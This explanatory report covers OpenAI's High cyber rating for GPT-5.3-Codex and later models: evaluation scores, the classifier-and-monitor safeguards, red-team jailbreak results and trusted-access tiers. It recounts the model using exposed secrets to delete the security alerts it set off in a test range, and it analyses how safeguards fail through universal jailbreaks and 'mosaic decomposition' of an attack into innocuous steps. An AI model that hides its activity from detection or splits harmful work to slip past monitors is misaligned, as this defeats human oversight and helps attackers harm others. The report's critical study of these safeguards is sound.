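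### Results on the three tests

For the CTFs, OpenAI used publicly available challenges that require combining at least two exploitation steps. It gave the model a Linux machine with common hacking tools and ran each challenge 16 times. It scored the results with pass@12, which credits the model if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex scored level with GPT-5.2-Codex, so the CTFs gave OpenAI no new reason to change the rating. OpenAI concedes that the CTFs also leave out much of a real campaign, including deceiving people and adapting to defenders.

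CVE-Bench is a public benchmark of real vulnerabilities in web applications. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble setting up the rest. The model received a general description of its task but no source code or description of the flaw. OpenAI ran each task three times and reported how often a single attempt succeeded, which makes this a better test of consistency than the CTFs. But OpenAI's experts consider the vulnerabilities relatively straightforward, and the benchmark doesn't cover flaws in operating systems, which OpenAI considers more relevant to serious attacks.

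GPT-5.2-Codex had stayed below High because it was not consistent enough, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored only slightly higher on CVE-Bench, 90% against 87%. Three runs of 34 tasks make 102 attempts, so the scores correspond to about 92 and 89 successes. If the attempts were independent, two equally able models would differ by three or more successes about half the time.

In March 2026 OpenAI treated its next release, GPT-5.4 Thinking, as High because it met every canary threshold. The model scored 86.27% on CVE-Bench (88 successes out of 102), one success fewer than GPT-5.2-Codex, whose 87% had been too low in December. OpenAI may have lowered the threshold in the meantime, or it may judge consistency on more than this score. Outsiders can't tell why the lower score was enough, because OpenAI hasn't published the threshold.

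The change was much larger on the cyber range, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. GPT-5.2-Codex had solved one of its 8 by a route that OpenAI never intended, and OpenAI closed that route before GPT-5.3-Codex tried the scenario and failed. Excluding that scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex leads by 12 to 7 out of 14.

GPT-5.3-Codex passed three scenarios that no earlier model in OpenAI's comparison had solved. In one, it noticed without prompting that a server was running a modified program, analysed the program and exploited it. Earlier models had done this only when the testers supplied key technical details. In another, it kept control of a machine over an unreliable connection. It also found a flaw by probing a network service directly, although OpenAI had expected models to look the flaw up online.

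GPT-5.3-Codex also found mistakes in the range itself. A logging service exposed secrets, and in one scenario the model used them to delete the security alerts it had set off. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model kept trying similar methods without success, and OpenAI recorded a failure. Real networks contain similar mistakes, so the episode is still evidence of skill.

That scenario also most resembled a defended system, because detection software temporarily locks out an intruder who sets off too many alarms at once. OpenAI acknowledges that its range doesn't yet represent a hardened target with defences and monitoring that could disrupt an attack, and that a real network would contain more distractions. A model could therefore pass nearly every scenario and still fail against the "reasonably hardened targets" in the definition of High.

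### What a pass on the cyber range means

OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. If the trials are independent and the model succeeds in each with probability p, the chance of a pass is 1 − (1 − p)^16. A model with only a 5% chance of success in each trial would therefore have about a 56% chance of passing.

The last column below shows how many of the 15 scenarios a model would pass on average if it had the same chance of success in each.

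| Chance of success per trial | Chance of passing a scenario | Average passes out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 56% | 8.4 |
| 10% | 81% | 12.2 |
| 25% | 99% | 14.8 |

Real scenarios differ in difficulty, so no model fits a single row of the table. But the table shows that a count of passes can reveal little about how much a model has improved. A rise from 8 passes to 12 could mean that the chance of success grew from about 5% to about 10%, or that the model went from almost never to almost always succeeding in four scenarios, which would be a very different advance. OpenAI says the model handles the unreliable connection reliably, but it doesn't publish the number of successes in each scenario.

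A lenient pass mark makes some sense for a canary threshold, which should err towards raising the alarm. Some attackers can also fail many times and still succeed, such as those who need only a few victims out of thousands of potential ones. But against a single company that watches its network, 15 failed attempts would probably give the attacker away. OpenAI measures consistency on fairly simple web flaws, while it scores long attacks by their best result. None of its three tests measures whether a model can carry out a long attack consistently, which a large criminal operation would need.

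### What outside testers found

Irregular tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72% at vulnerability research and exploitation, and 53% at evading detection. It did not score higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking in any of these categories. OpenAI had not treated that earlier, general-purpose model as High.

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
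|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, run by OpenAI | 86% | 90% | 87% | Below 86% |
| Cyber range, run by OpenAI | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 8 of 15 | At least 7 of 15 |
| Network attacks, run by Irregular | 88% | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research, run by Irregular | 73% | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evasion, run by Irregular | 48% | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | 5 of 11 solved | None solved | None solved | 1 solved |
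| Treated as High in cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The comparison is imperfect. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software but ran GPT-5.2 Thinking in its own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Differences in test setup can change a score considerably. Irregular measured GPT-5.2-Codex at 79% on network attacks in December, but at 68% when it retested the model for the February comparison. On the cyber range, OpenAI hadn't run GPT-5.2 Thinking on the newest scenarios and counted them as failures, so the model's true result may be higher than 7.

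Of Irregular's tests, CyScenarioBench is the most similar to OpenAI's cyber range. It measures whether a model can plan a multi-stage attack, choose between possible paths, stay within constraints and recover when something goes wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the 11 challenges. A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 5, with an average success rate of only 11%, but it did slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's range. The two tests of long attacks rank the models in opposite order, and neither ranking deserves much confidence by itself.

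The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, produced the most direct evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex might be High. Its security experts used the model to find previously unknown bugs in open-source and proprietary software, and planned to disclose them responsibly. The model was still producing new results after processing at least 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and working for tens of hours. This is stronger evidence than a CTF score because nobody had prepared the bugs for the model to find. But OpenAI doesn't report how many bugs the experts found, how serious they were or how much the experts guided the search. And the definition of High requires a model to automate exploitation as well as discovery.

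The results make it plausible that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessor at long attacks on undefended networks, and show that it could help experts find new flaws. They don't show a clear jump in capability between December and February. If OpenAI couldn't rule out a High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, it had little basis for ruling one out for GPT-5.2-Codex seven weeks earlier.

### The cost of each kind of error

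If OpenAI rates a borderline model below High and the model proves dangerous, attackers can use it without the safeguards that a High rating requires. OpenAI could add those safeguards later, because the model runs on servers it controls, but this wouldn't undo the damage done in the meantime. If OpenAI rates the model High and it proves harmless, defenders face unnecessary restrictions until OpenAI lifts them.

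Suppose safeguards do harm C, mostly by blocking or delaying legitimate work, and would prevent harm L if the model really were High. They are worth applying when L times the probability that the model is High exceeds C. If L is 20 times C, any probability above 5% is enough. Since OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, L could be far more than 20 times C. On this reasoning, OpenAI was right to apply safeguards without waiting for proof that the model was High.

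The phrase "cannot rule out" applies equally to a model with a 1% chance of being High and one with a 60% chance, and OpenAI publishes no estimate. Tests rarely exclude a hidden ability completely, so the phrase, taken literally, could cover almost any strong model. The canary thresholds prevent this by marking a level below which OpenAI considers High ruled out. The thresholds still separate some models from others. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that scored 83.33% on CVE-Bench, below High.

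An unnecessary High rating could hinder legitimate work and would draw staff away from the models that most need their attention. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it acknowledged that restrictions against misuse had historically "created friction for good-faith work". The new protections sent some requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, although OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion" of traffic, according to its developer guide, *Cyber Safety*.

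### The precedent in biology

OpenAI had taken the same approach to biological weapons in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who thought releasing the system without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers.

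OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating a month later. In March 2026 it concluded that GPT-5 "in fact did not reach High capability in biology". The main evidence was a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a physical laboratory. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. A broader estimate was that the models made novices about 1.4 times as successful, but the 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered them slightly or helped them substantially. GPT-5 became available only partway through the trial.

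By OpenAI's account, at least one of its precautionary ratings was too high, and OpenAI took about seven months to say so. It didn't have the trial's results in August 2025, so this doesn't make the original decision wrong. OpenAI also said at the time that it mainly wanted to be ready for later versions. Those versions did have stronger biology skills, and OpenAI still treats them as High.

The trial shows how much test scores can mislead. GPT-5 did well enough on written biology questions to worry OpenAI, yet the models gave novices little measurable help in a real laboratory. The same could be true of GPT-5.3-Codex, whose scores came mostly from prepared exercises without defenders. OpenAI's evidence included no comparable experiment on cyber operations. A closer test would put the model on a cyber range with current patches, ordinary clutter and a team trying to detect it, and would count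 every attempt. OpenAI would have a reason to lower the rating if the model kept failing, and would have the proof it lacked in February if the model repeatedly succeeded.

### Whether the rating is also publicity

A High rating is a public warning about a model, but it also shows that the model is capable, so customers who want a strong coding assistant may take it as a recommendation. OpenAI had already presented cyber skill as a selling point in December, when *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) described that model as the most advanced for professional software engineering and "defensive cybersecurity".

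OpenAI's announcements in February give this suspicion some support, since a failure to rule out a capability became something close to a finding within hours. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the model as High, but its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), called it the first model "we classify as High", while repeating that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less careful when he wrote on X that this was "our first model that hits 'high'". Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, explained his words as a belief that the model could meaningfully enable real-world cyber harm.

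The launch post also gave CTF scores of 77.6% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the two models are level in the system card. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. The post may have used a different scoring rule, such as allowing fewer attempts, in which case both results could be accurate. But the launch post reached most readers, and its scores made the new model look like a bigger advance.

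However, the rating led OpenAI to delay access through its API, which other companies use to build its models into their products, at a time when, as Goldman reported, it believed it had finally pulled ahead in AI coding. OpenAI also published the limits of its own tests and Irregular's unflattering results, which a company interested only in publicity could have left out. It kept using the rating after it was no longer new, and by August 2026 it was treating the new models for all ChatGPT users, including free users, as High in cybersecurity.

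## The safeguards released with GPT-5.3-Codex

Because GPT-5.3-Codex was rated High, OpenAI had to have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. The company trained the model to decline some requests, used automated systems to monitor its conversations, and recorded each account's activity over time.

Suppose a developer works for the company that makes the library software that let any member read a stranger's loans. She asks GPT-5.3-Codex to search the whole program for flaws and write a working exploit for each, because her colleagues fix bugs faster when they have proof. An intruder with a copy of the code could send the same request.

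### Three classes of request

OpenAI based its safeguards on a study of how cyberattacks could cause severe harm. The study covers long, coordinated campaigns, such as espionage or large-scale financial attacks, and excludes ordinary phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. OpenAI concluded that it could best assess the risk by looking at whole campaigns instead of single actions. But a campaign reaches the company as separate messages, and the study produced a taxonomy for classifying them.

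| Class | What it covers | Everyday example | How OpenAI trained the model to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational work that could plausibly help an attacker | Explaining why a login page should limit password guesses | Help fully |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, autonomous searches for vulnerabilities, large-scale scanning, or attack tools aimed at hardened systems, without theft or damage | Searching a company's software for unknown flaws and proving that they work | Help as far as possible but leave out high-risk details |
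| Harmful action | Unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems, such as stealing passwords or data | Copying members' records from another library's server | Refuse |

The developer's request is high-risk dual use because the model would search for vulnerabilities on its own and exploit them. The request would be low-risk if she asked only how a missing check exposes members' loans. If she told the model to run the exploit against another library and copy its records, she would be requesting a harmful action.

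The line between high-risk use and harmful action depends partly on the user's purpose, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges can be hard to determine. OpenAI therefore prohibits harmful actions for all users but decides who can get high-risk help based on how much it trusts them.

### Refusal training and safe completion

The first safeguard on the developer's request is the model's own training. GPT-5.3-Codex should refuse harmful actions outright. For high-risk requests, OpenAI trained it to use "safe completion", giving the most useful answer it can without the dangerous part. For example, the model might show the developer where the check is missing and write the patch, but not provide the exploit.

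OpenAI's two descriptions of this training do not quite agree. In its summary of the safeguards, OpenAI says the model completes dual-use requests and holds back only on destructive actions, but in its detailed account it says the model switches to safe completion for high-risk requests. It also says that any logged-in user has the High-level capabilities by default. The training seems to have left a good deal of high-risk help available, with continued access depending on the monitors and account rules.

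OpenAI tested the training on real user data and invented scenarios, with an emphasis on ambiguous cases. GPT-5.3-Codex followed the company's policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex did and slightly less often than GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI accepted the small decline because the new model was more helpful with legitimate security work.

Codex, the software through which customers use the model, also runs it in a sandbox without network access by default. This protects users from accidents and malicious web pages, but it would hardly slow an attacker using the model, because users can switch the network on.

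### The fast classifier and the slow monitor

While the model works, a small classifier checks only whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. OpenAI set it to detect at least 90% of cybersecurity content in a sample that resembled real traffic. Most coding requests presumably get no further checks, so OpenAI doesn't have to examine every message closely.

The classifier passes the developer's request to a slower monitor, which OpenAI calls the safety reasoner. This language model determines which class of the taxonomy a piece of text belongs to. It resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, a model OpenAI publishes for sorting content according to a written policy. The monitor checks the user's prompts and GPT-5.3-Codex's answers and tool calls (the commands it issues while working), so it can still flag a mildly worded request once GPT-5.3-Codex starts to act on it.

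OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and borderline examples of high-risk and low-risk use. Cybersecurity experts labelled each case by hand. The table gives OpenAI's results and what they would mean for 1,000 items that should be flagged.

| | Recall | Precision | Caught out of 1,000 | Wrongly flagged alongside them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
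| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 778 | About 1,320 |
| Model answers | 88.8% | 24.1% | 888 | About 2,800 |

The last column is calculated from the precision. If the 778 prompts caught make up 37.1% of all flags, there must be about 2,100 flags, and the other 1,320 or so are mistakes. For answers, the monitor makes roughly three mistakes for every correct flag.

The monitor is meant to flag high-risk dual use as well as harmful actions, so a flag on the library developer would count as correct even though she has done nothing wrong. The share of flagged users who are attackers must therefore be lower than the precision figures, even on this test.

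The monitor checks only the messages that the fast classifier flags, so a dangerous prompt gets through if either stage misses it. If the classifier caught exactly 90% of dangerous prompts, the monitor caught 77.8% of those that reached it, and their errors were unrelated, the pair would catch about 70%. The true figure is probably higher, because blatant requests for hacking are easier to recognise as cybersecurity than an average message on the subject.

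The monitor also checks the model's replies. If its errors on prompts and replies were unrelated, it would miss about 2.5% of dangerous exchanges at both stages. But a disguise that makes a prompt look harmless may also make the reply look harmless, so the true figure is likely to be higher for a skilled attacker.

### Why most flags would be wrong in ordinary traffic

The hard cases do not show how the monitor performs on ordinary traffic, where most messages are easier to judge and dangerous ones are much rarer. OpenAI hasn't published error rates for ordinary traffic, so the following figures are only illustrative.

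Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged requests, or about 8%, are harmful.

A flag is still strong evidence in this example, because a harmful request is 90 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. But harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so about 11 harmless requests are flagged for every harmful one (999 ÷ 90). For half the flags to be right, the monitor could flag no more than about 0.09% of harmless requests. That is about a tenth of its rate in this example, which most people would already consider low.

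If staff spent five minutes on each flag, they would spend about 900 hours reviewing flags from the million requests, including more than 830 hours on harmless ones. OpenAI reduces this load with automated analysis and sends only some high-risk cases to human reviewers. False alarms still annoy customers, and OpenAI acknowledges that they also create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem that can delay the discovery of real attackers.

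At a 1% error rate, a developer who sends 200 harmless requests a day would have about two of them wrongly flagged. In practice, errors are probably concentrated among people who write login pages, network tools and security tests, because that code resembles an attacker's.

In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) collected complaints that developers had filed on GitHub, where OpenAI hosts Codex's code. One developer reported being flagged while reorganising the interface of his own program, and another while preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. Neither task had much to do with security. Vaughan concludes that false alarms were common enough to affect everyday development, but his list can't be used to calculate a rate because people with no complaint had no reason to write in.

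### Rerouting to GPT-5.2

When OpenAI's systems detected enough suspicious activity, they sent the user's requests to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI considered less capable at cybersecurity. This depended mainly on the user's record, not on a single message. The library developer might get her first exploit without trouble and find a week later that a different model was answering all her questions, including those about page layouts.

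A user who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by verifying their identity. OpenAI recognised that this would not suit everyone, and planned to check individual requests rather than whole accounts in most cases.

Rerouting limits an attacker only to the extent that the fallback model is weaker. GPT-5.2 Thinking performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in Irregular's tests, but worse on OpenAI's cyber range. These results suggest that rerouting somewhat reduced an attacker's ability to carry out long attacks but had little other effect. That may have been enough for OpenAI, since long attacks were its main reason for treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

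OpenAI was slow to tell users about the switch. At first, only an early test version of its command-line tool showed a notice, and the company promised to add notices elsewhere within days. On 12 February 2026, a developer who felt that Codex had suddenly become slower checked the logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, the developer reported that the switch happened again after an identity check. Nobody in the thread established the cause. A user on OpenAI's developer forum accused the company of using "false triggers about cybersecurity" to take away access people already had.

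Notifying users of a switch also alerts attackers that the monitor has flagged something, which is a reason not to do it. But an attacker who watches the logs can find out anyway, as that developer did. Ordinary customers are the most likely to miss a silent switch, and they then get worse code without knowing why.

### Strikes, human review and identity checks

OpenAI tracks each account's accumulated risk as "strikes". Flagged sessions get further automated analysis, and experts review some of the more serious cases, considering how much damage the activity could do and what the user seems to intend. Depending on what they find, OpenAI can warn the user, restrict access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

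An imprecise monitor is much more useful if OpenAI adds up each account's flags than if it acts on every flag. With the same illustrative error rates, if OpenAI reviewed only accounts with at least eight flags in 200 requests, an ordinary developer would average two flags and have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reviewed. An attacker who made 100 harmful requests among the 200 would average about 91 flags.

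The method works less well for security professionals. If the monitor flagged a fifth of the library developer's requests, she would have about 40 flags and would look more like the attacker than like her colleagues. OpenAI requires users who frequently rely on high-risk dual-use help to verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for defenders, or lose the advanced capabilities. It doesn't define "frequently". Verified members are still monitored and can lose their access if they keep seeking help with harmful actions.

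Accounts are harder to judge when one business serves many people through OpenAI's API. OpenAI lets such a business attach a "safety identifier" to each end user's requests, so that one person's misuse need not affect the rest. Under *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's API rules as of late November 2026, OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organisation that doesn't use these identifiers if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the organisation does use them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Customers can appeal rather than wait for the seven-day restriction to end.

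### Results of the safeguard tests

Before the release, expert red-teamers (people a developer asks to attack its safeguards) spent 3,526 hours testing the slow monitor in two campaigns. They used earlier models, from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex, and the monitor blocked anything it classed as high-risk or harmful.

In one campaign, testers looked for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI supplied six prohibited requests and counted a jailbreak as complete if it consistently produced forbidden answers to all six. In 1,375 hours the testers made 21 submissions, of which 6 were complete and 14 partial, meaning they worked in at least four of the six cases. That averages about 230 hours per complete jailbreak, but groups varied widely. OpenAI noticed that the more skilled groups succeeded faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none.

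In the other campaign, testers spent 2,151 hours searching for material that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. They filed 279 reports, and expert reviewers confirmed 132 as misses, about one for every 16 hours. Because the testers were looking for mistakes, this rate doesn't measure how often the monitor misses ordinary misuse. OpenAI concluded that the monitor still needed hardening and planned to fix the gaps, but did not consider the jailbreaks serious enough to delay the release.

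The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed far less time. Its testers developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours of manual work. It succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. The institute tested a version with the monitor switched on and blocking. The monitor's recall on prompts is also 77.8%, but this is a coincidence.

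This result depends heavily on the allowance of 200 attempts. If every request had been equally difficult, a success rate of about 0.75% per attempt, or roughly one in 130, would have been enough to produce it. The requests surely varied in difficulty, and some may have succeeded almost immediately. On the live service, though, a user who needed dozens of attempts would accumulate flags on their account.

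### Whether the remaining risk was "sufficiently minimized"

OpenAI argued that new universal jailbreaks, though possible, would be difficult to find, that its monitoring could still catch people who used one, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. It runs a bug bounty that pays people for reporting such weaknesses. The Safety Advisory Group found the risk of severe harm sufficiently minimized, based on these arguments and a longer internal report that OpenAI kept private because attackers could use the details.

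The test results only partly support the claim about difficulty. An amateur would probably have failed, but ten hours is little time for a state intelligence service or an organised criminal group, the kind of attacker that OpenAI's own study of severe harm is about. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, arguing that if testers find six complete jailbreaks, many more exist, and that OpenAI was relying on inconvenience and on the unwillingness of highly skilled people to help attackers. He conceded that this had worked so far.

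The claim about detection is weakened by OpenAI's reliance on the same monitor that the red-teamers were trying to evade, because much of its account enforcement begins with a flag from that monitor. A jailbreak that gets the model to help but doesn't evade the monitor would still expose the attacker. One that also evades the monitor prevents the flag that would have triggered a review, so the monitor and the account review can fail together. Failed attempts may still expose the attacker, and OpenAI's investigators can follow leads from outside the conversation, but the company has not published how often either happens.

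Quick repairs help only once OpenAI knows about a jailbreak. Amateurs tend to publish the jailbreaks they find, but an intelligence service would have good reason to keep one secret and continue using it.

OpenAI listed several remaining risks. Its monitors might raise too many false alarms, a malicious user might pass the vetting for trusted access, and a banned one might return under a new identity. Undiscovered universal jailbreaks might exist, and experts might disagree about how to label borderline cases. Mowshowitz thought the real danger in labeling was instead that experts might agree and all be wrong, leaving a gap that a model or an attacker could find.

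The most serious risk seems to be what OpenAI calls "mosaic decomposition", in which an attacker splits a campaign into small steps that each count as low-risk dual use. The model helps fully with each step, as it was trained to. Although OpenAI had decided that campaigns were the proper unit of risk, its monitor sorts individual messages, and no single step warrants a flag. An account's record is built mainly from flags, so the attacker's stays clean. OpenAI described the risk as "under-studied", although GTG-1002's operators had split up their intrusions in much the same way five months earlier.

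OpenAI's argument is therefore reasonably strong for unskilled or impatient attackers, but weak for a patient group with its own experts. Releasing the model may still have been sound, because there was little evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate attacks on defended systems, and a model that can't do so is unlikely to cause severe harm however weak its safeguards are. But doubts about the model's ability don't show that its safeguards were sufficient, which is what OpenAI had committed to showing.

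OpenAI's case for the safeguards would have been much stronger with two measurements that the Preparedness Framework suggests: the time needed to block a new jailbreak and the number of accounts a tester can create undetected. The public summary contains neither, although the internal report may. A realistic test would have given skilled testers ordinary accounts on the live service, asked them to complete a simulated campaign in small steps, and counted how many finished before OpenAI stopped them.

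### The extension to GPT-5.4 Thinking

A month later, OpenAI applied the safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, calls it the first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability. OpenAI kept the threat model, the taxonomy and the two-stage monitor. It also trained the new model to avoid unnecessary refusals and excessive warnings.

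The main change was that OpenAI stopped rerouting cyber requests to a weaker model. Instead, it blocked individual messages for customers who had an agreement that OpenAI would not retain their data and who had not joined the trusted-access programme. OpenAI doesn't explain why it singled them out, but the likely reason is that its staff can't review conversations the company hasn't kept. For other customers, it continued to monitor use and act against accounts afterwards. Accounts that passed certain thresholds of high-risk content could also face human review.

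Under the February system, a run of flags could have moved all of the library developer's work to GPT-5.2. From March, she would either lose a single answer or, on an ordinary account, keep working with the same model until OpenAI decided to review her record. Vaughan's guide, written at the end of April, still describes GPT-5.4 users as subject to rerouting, which conflicts with OpenAI's account.

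The new blocks are "asynchronous", meaning that the check runs alongside the model and the service doesn't wait for the check to finish before sending an answer. This keeps the service fast, but part of an answer may reach the user before the block takes effect. The API rules from November warn customers that an error can arrive in the middle of a reply.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking's own behaviour on challenging cyber requests. On examples drawn from real use, the model avoided unsafe answers 97.8% of the time, up from 96.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On invented examples, it did so 98.7% of the time, down from 99.3%. The section on cyber safeguards gives no new error rates for the monitor, so outsiders can't tell whether the monitor had improved since February. Knowing this would have been useful because many more people were about to use a model with these protections, and a smaller share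 of them would be attackers.

By early June, OpenAI had withdrawn both GPT-5.3-Codex and its fallback from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers. In a thread about the withdrawal on OpenAI's developer forum, KenkoGeek (2026) asked for GPT-5.3-Codex back. Later in 2026, according to OpenAI's account of how it prepared for Astra, the company added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, which check a model's internal calculations instead of its text for signs of misuse. For the same release, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and committed to continuing the search while the model was in use.

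## Trusted access, or giving verified defenders more than the public

A request for exploits looks the same whether it comes from the library developer or an intruder with a copy of her code, so OpenAI also tries to find out who is asking. Under trusted access, an AI company gives verified users cyber help that it withholds from the general public.

Banks check customers' identities to combat money laundering. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggested that AI companies copy these "know-your-customer" checks for models with dual-use abilities. A company could also ask applicants to state their intended use and then review their statements, as many universities do with dual-use research.

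*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed a much stricter procedure for cybersecurity than the one OpenAI started with. The AI company, or a third party acting for it, would confirm that an applicant organisation legally exists, assess its security practices and run background checks on the staff who would use the model. Access could end once the organisation finished a specific job, such as patching one program. For the riskiest models, staff might have to work at secured terminals inside a controlled building.

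### From an identity check to a separate model

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, and a company could ask its OpenAI representative to approve a whole team. Willison (2026) writes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that the individual check used a photo of a government-issued identity document, which the verification company Persona processed. Such checks are cheap, with prices starting at $2 each at one service cited in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025).

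Verified users could do high-risk dual-use work without OpenAI moving them to the weaker GPT-5.2. They still could not use the model to steal data, create or spread malware, or test systems destructively or without permission. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to a separate, invitation-only programme. At that point OpenAI wanted very few users to need trusted access.

By April, OpenAI was planning to give trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) added further tiers and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could also reverse engineer compiled software, or work out what a program does without its source code. Analysts need this to study malware because they usually don't have its source code.

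Some of OpenAI's partners had complained that earlier models refused dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, a few hundred users in all according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity*. US government agencies were not among them, but two government testing bodies, one American and one British, received the model for evaluation.

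### Three levels of access to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, set out three levels.

| Level | Who qualifies, and what OpenAI checks | What it unlocks | What stays blocked | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | Any customer, with no special check | General and programming work | Exploits, and much other high-risk dual-use help | Standard filters and account monitoring |
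| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Individuals who verify their identity, and organisations that OpenAI approves | Finding and ranking vulnerabilities, analysing malware, reverse engineering, checking patches | Stealing credentials, hiding in or keeping hold of a system, deploying malware, exploiting other people's systems | Filters that refuse less often |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (preview) | Defenders of critical infrastructure and selected partners, with stronger verification and account controls | Authorised penetration tests and other simulated attacks | Work outside the approved use | Misuse monitoring and feedback from partners |

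From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to turn on phishing-resistant account protection. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems offered this protection.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model at the top access level, mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. It did not expect the model to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test, and it recommended ordinary GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for most security work.

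### The same flaw at each level

OpenAI illustrated the levels with CVE-2025-55182, a critical flaw in React Server Components, which developers use to build websites. The React project had announced the flaw in December 2025. In the example, a user asks for a proof of concept with an exploit and a document explaining it.

At the default level, the service may stop the conversation and suggest that the user rephrase the request or join the programme. If it doesn't, GPT-5.5 does not write the exploit but provides tools for detecting affected versions and signs of an attack, and advice on the fix. This would be enough for someone who only needs to know whether to update a website.

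With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 creates a deliberately vulnerable test server and an exploit that works against it, and documents how to fix the flaw. A defender could also run the exploit against a patched copy to confirm that the patch stops the attack.

The user then asks the model to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the live test, though in the published example it runs the exploit only against the local test server.

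OpenAI presents the first request as a way to check a repair in an authorised environment, but neither the repair nor the authorisation appears in the prompt. The second prompt doesn't show who owns the website. The answers therefore differ only because of the account, and OpenAI relies on its earlier checks and on the user's honesty about the target.

### Daybreak Blue and Red

In August OpenAI divided Daybreak, its wider programme for cyber defenders, into two tiers, both open to approved individuals and organisations. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends the Daybreak Blue tier for most of them. This tier gives access to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen cyber requests, though the models can still refuse because of their training.

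Daybreak Red is for approved vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. It offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to be better at some specialised tasks, including finding zero-days. With this model, the top tier began to offer greater capability as well as fewer refusals. OpenAI rated the model High but not Critical, and reported using it to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. But the model scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them. OpenAI attributed the lower score to the model's reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed.

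For both tiers, OpenAI verifies identity, restricts use to approved purposes, requires legal attestations and monitors activity. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that confirms the account holder's login.

OpenAI measured how often each option completed advanced requests, such as those for getting around a login or combining several exploits.

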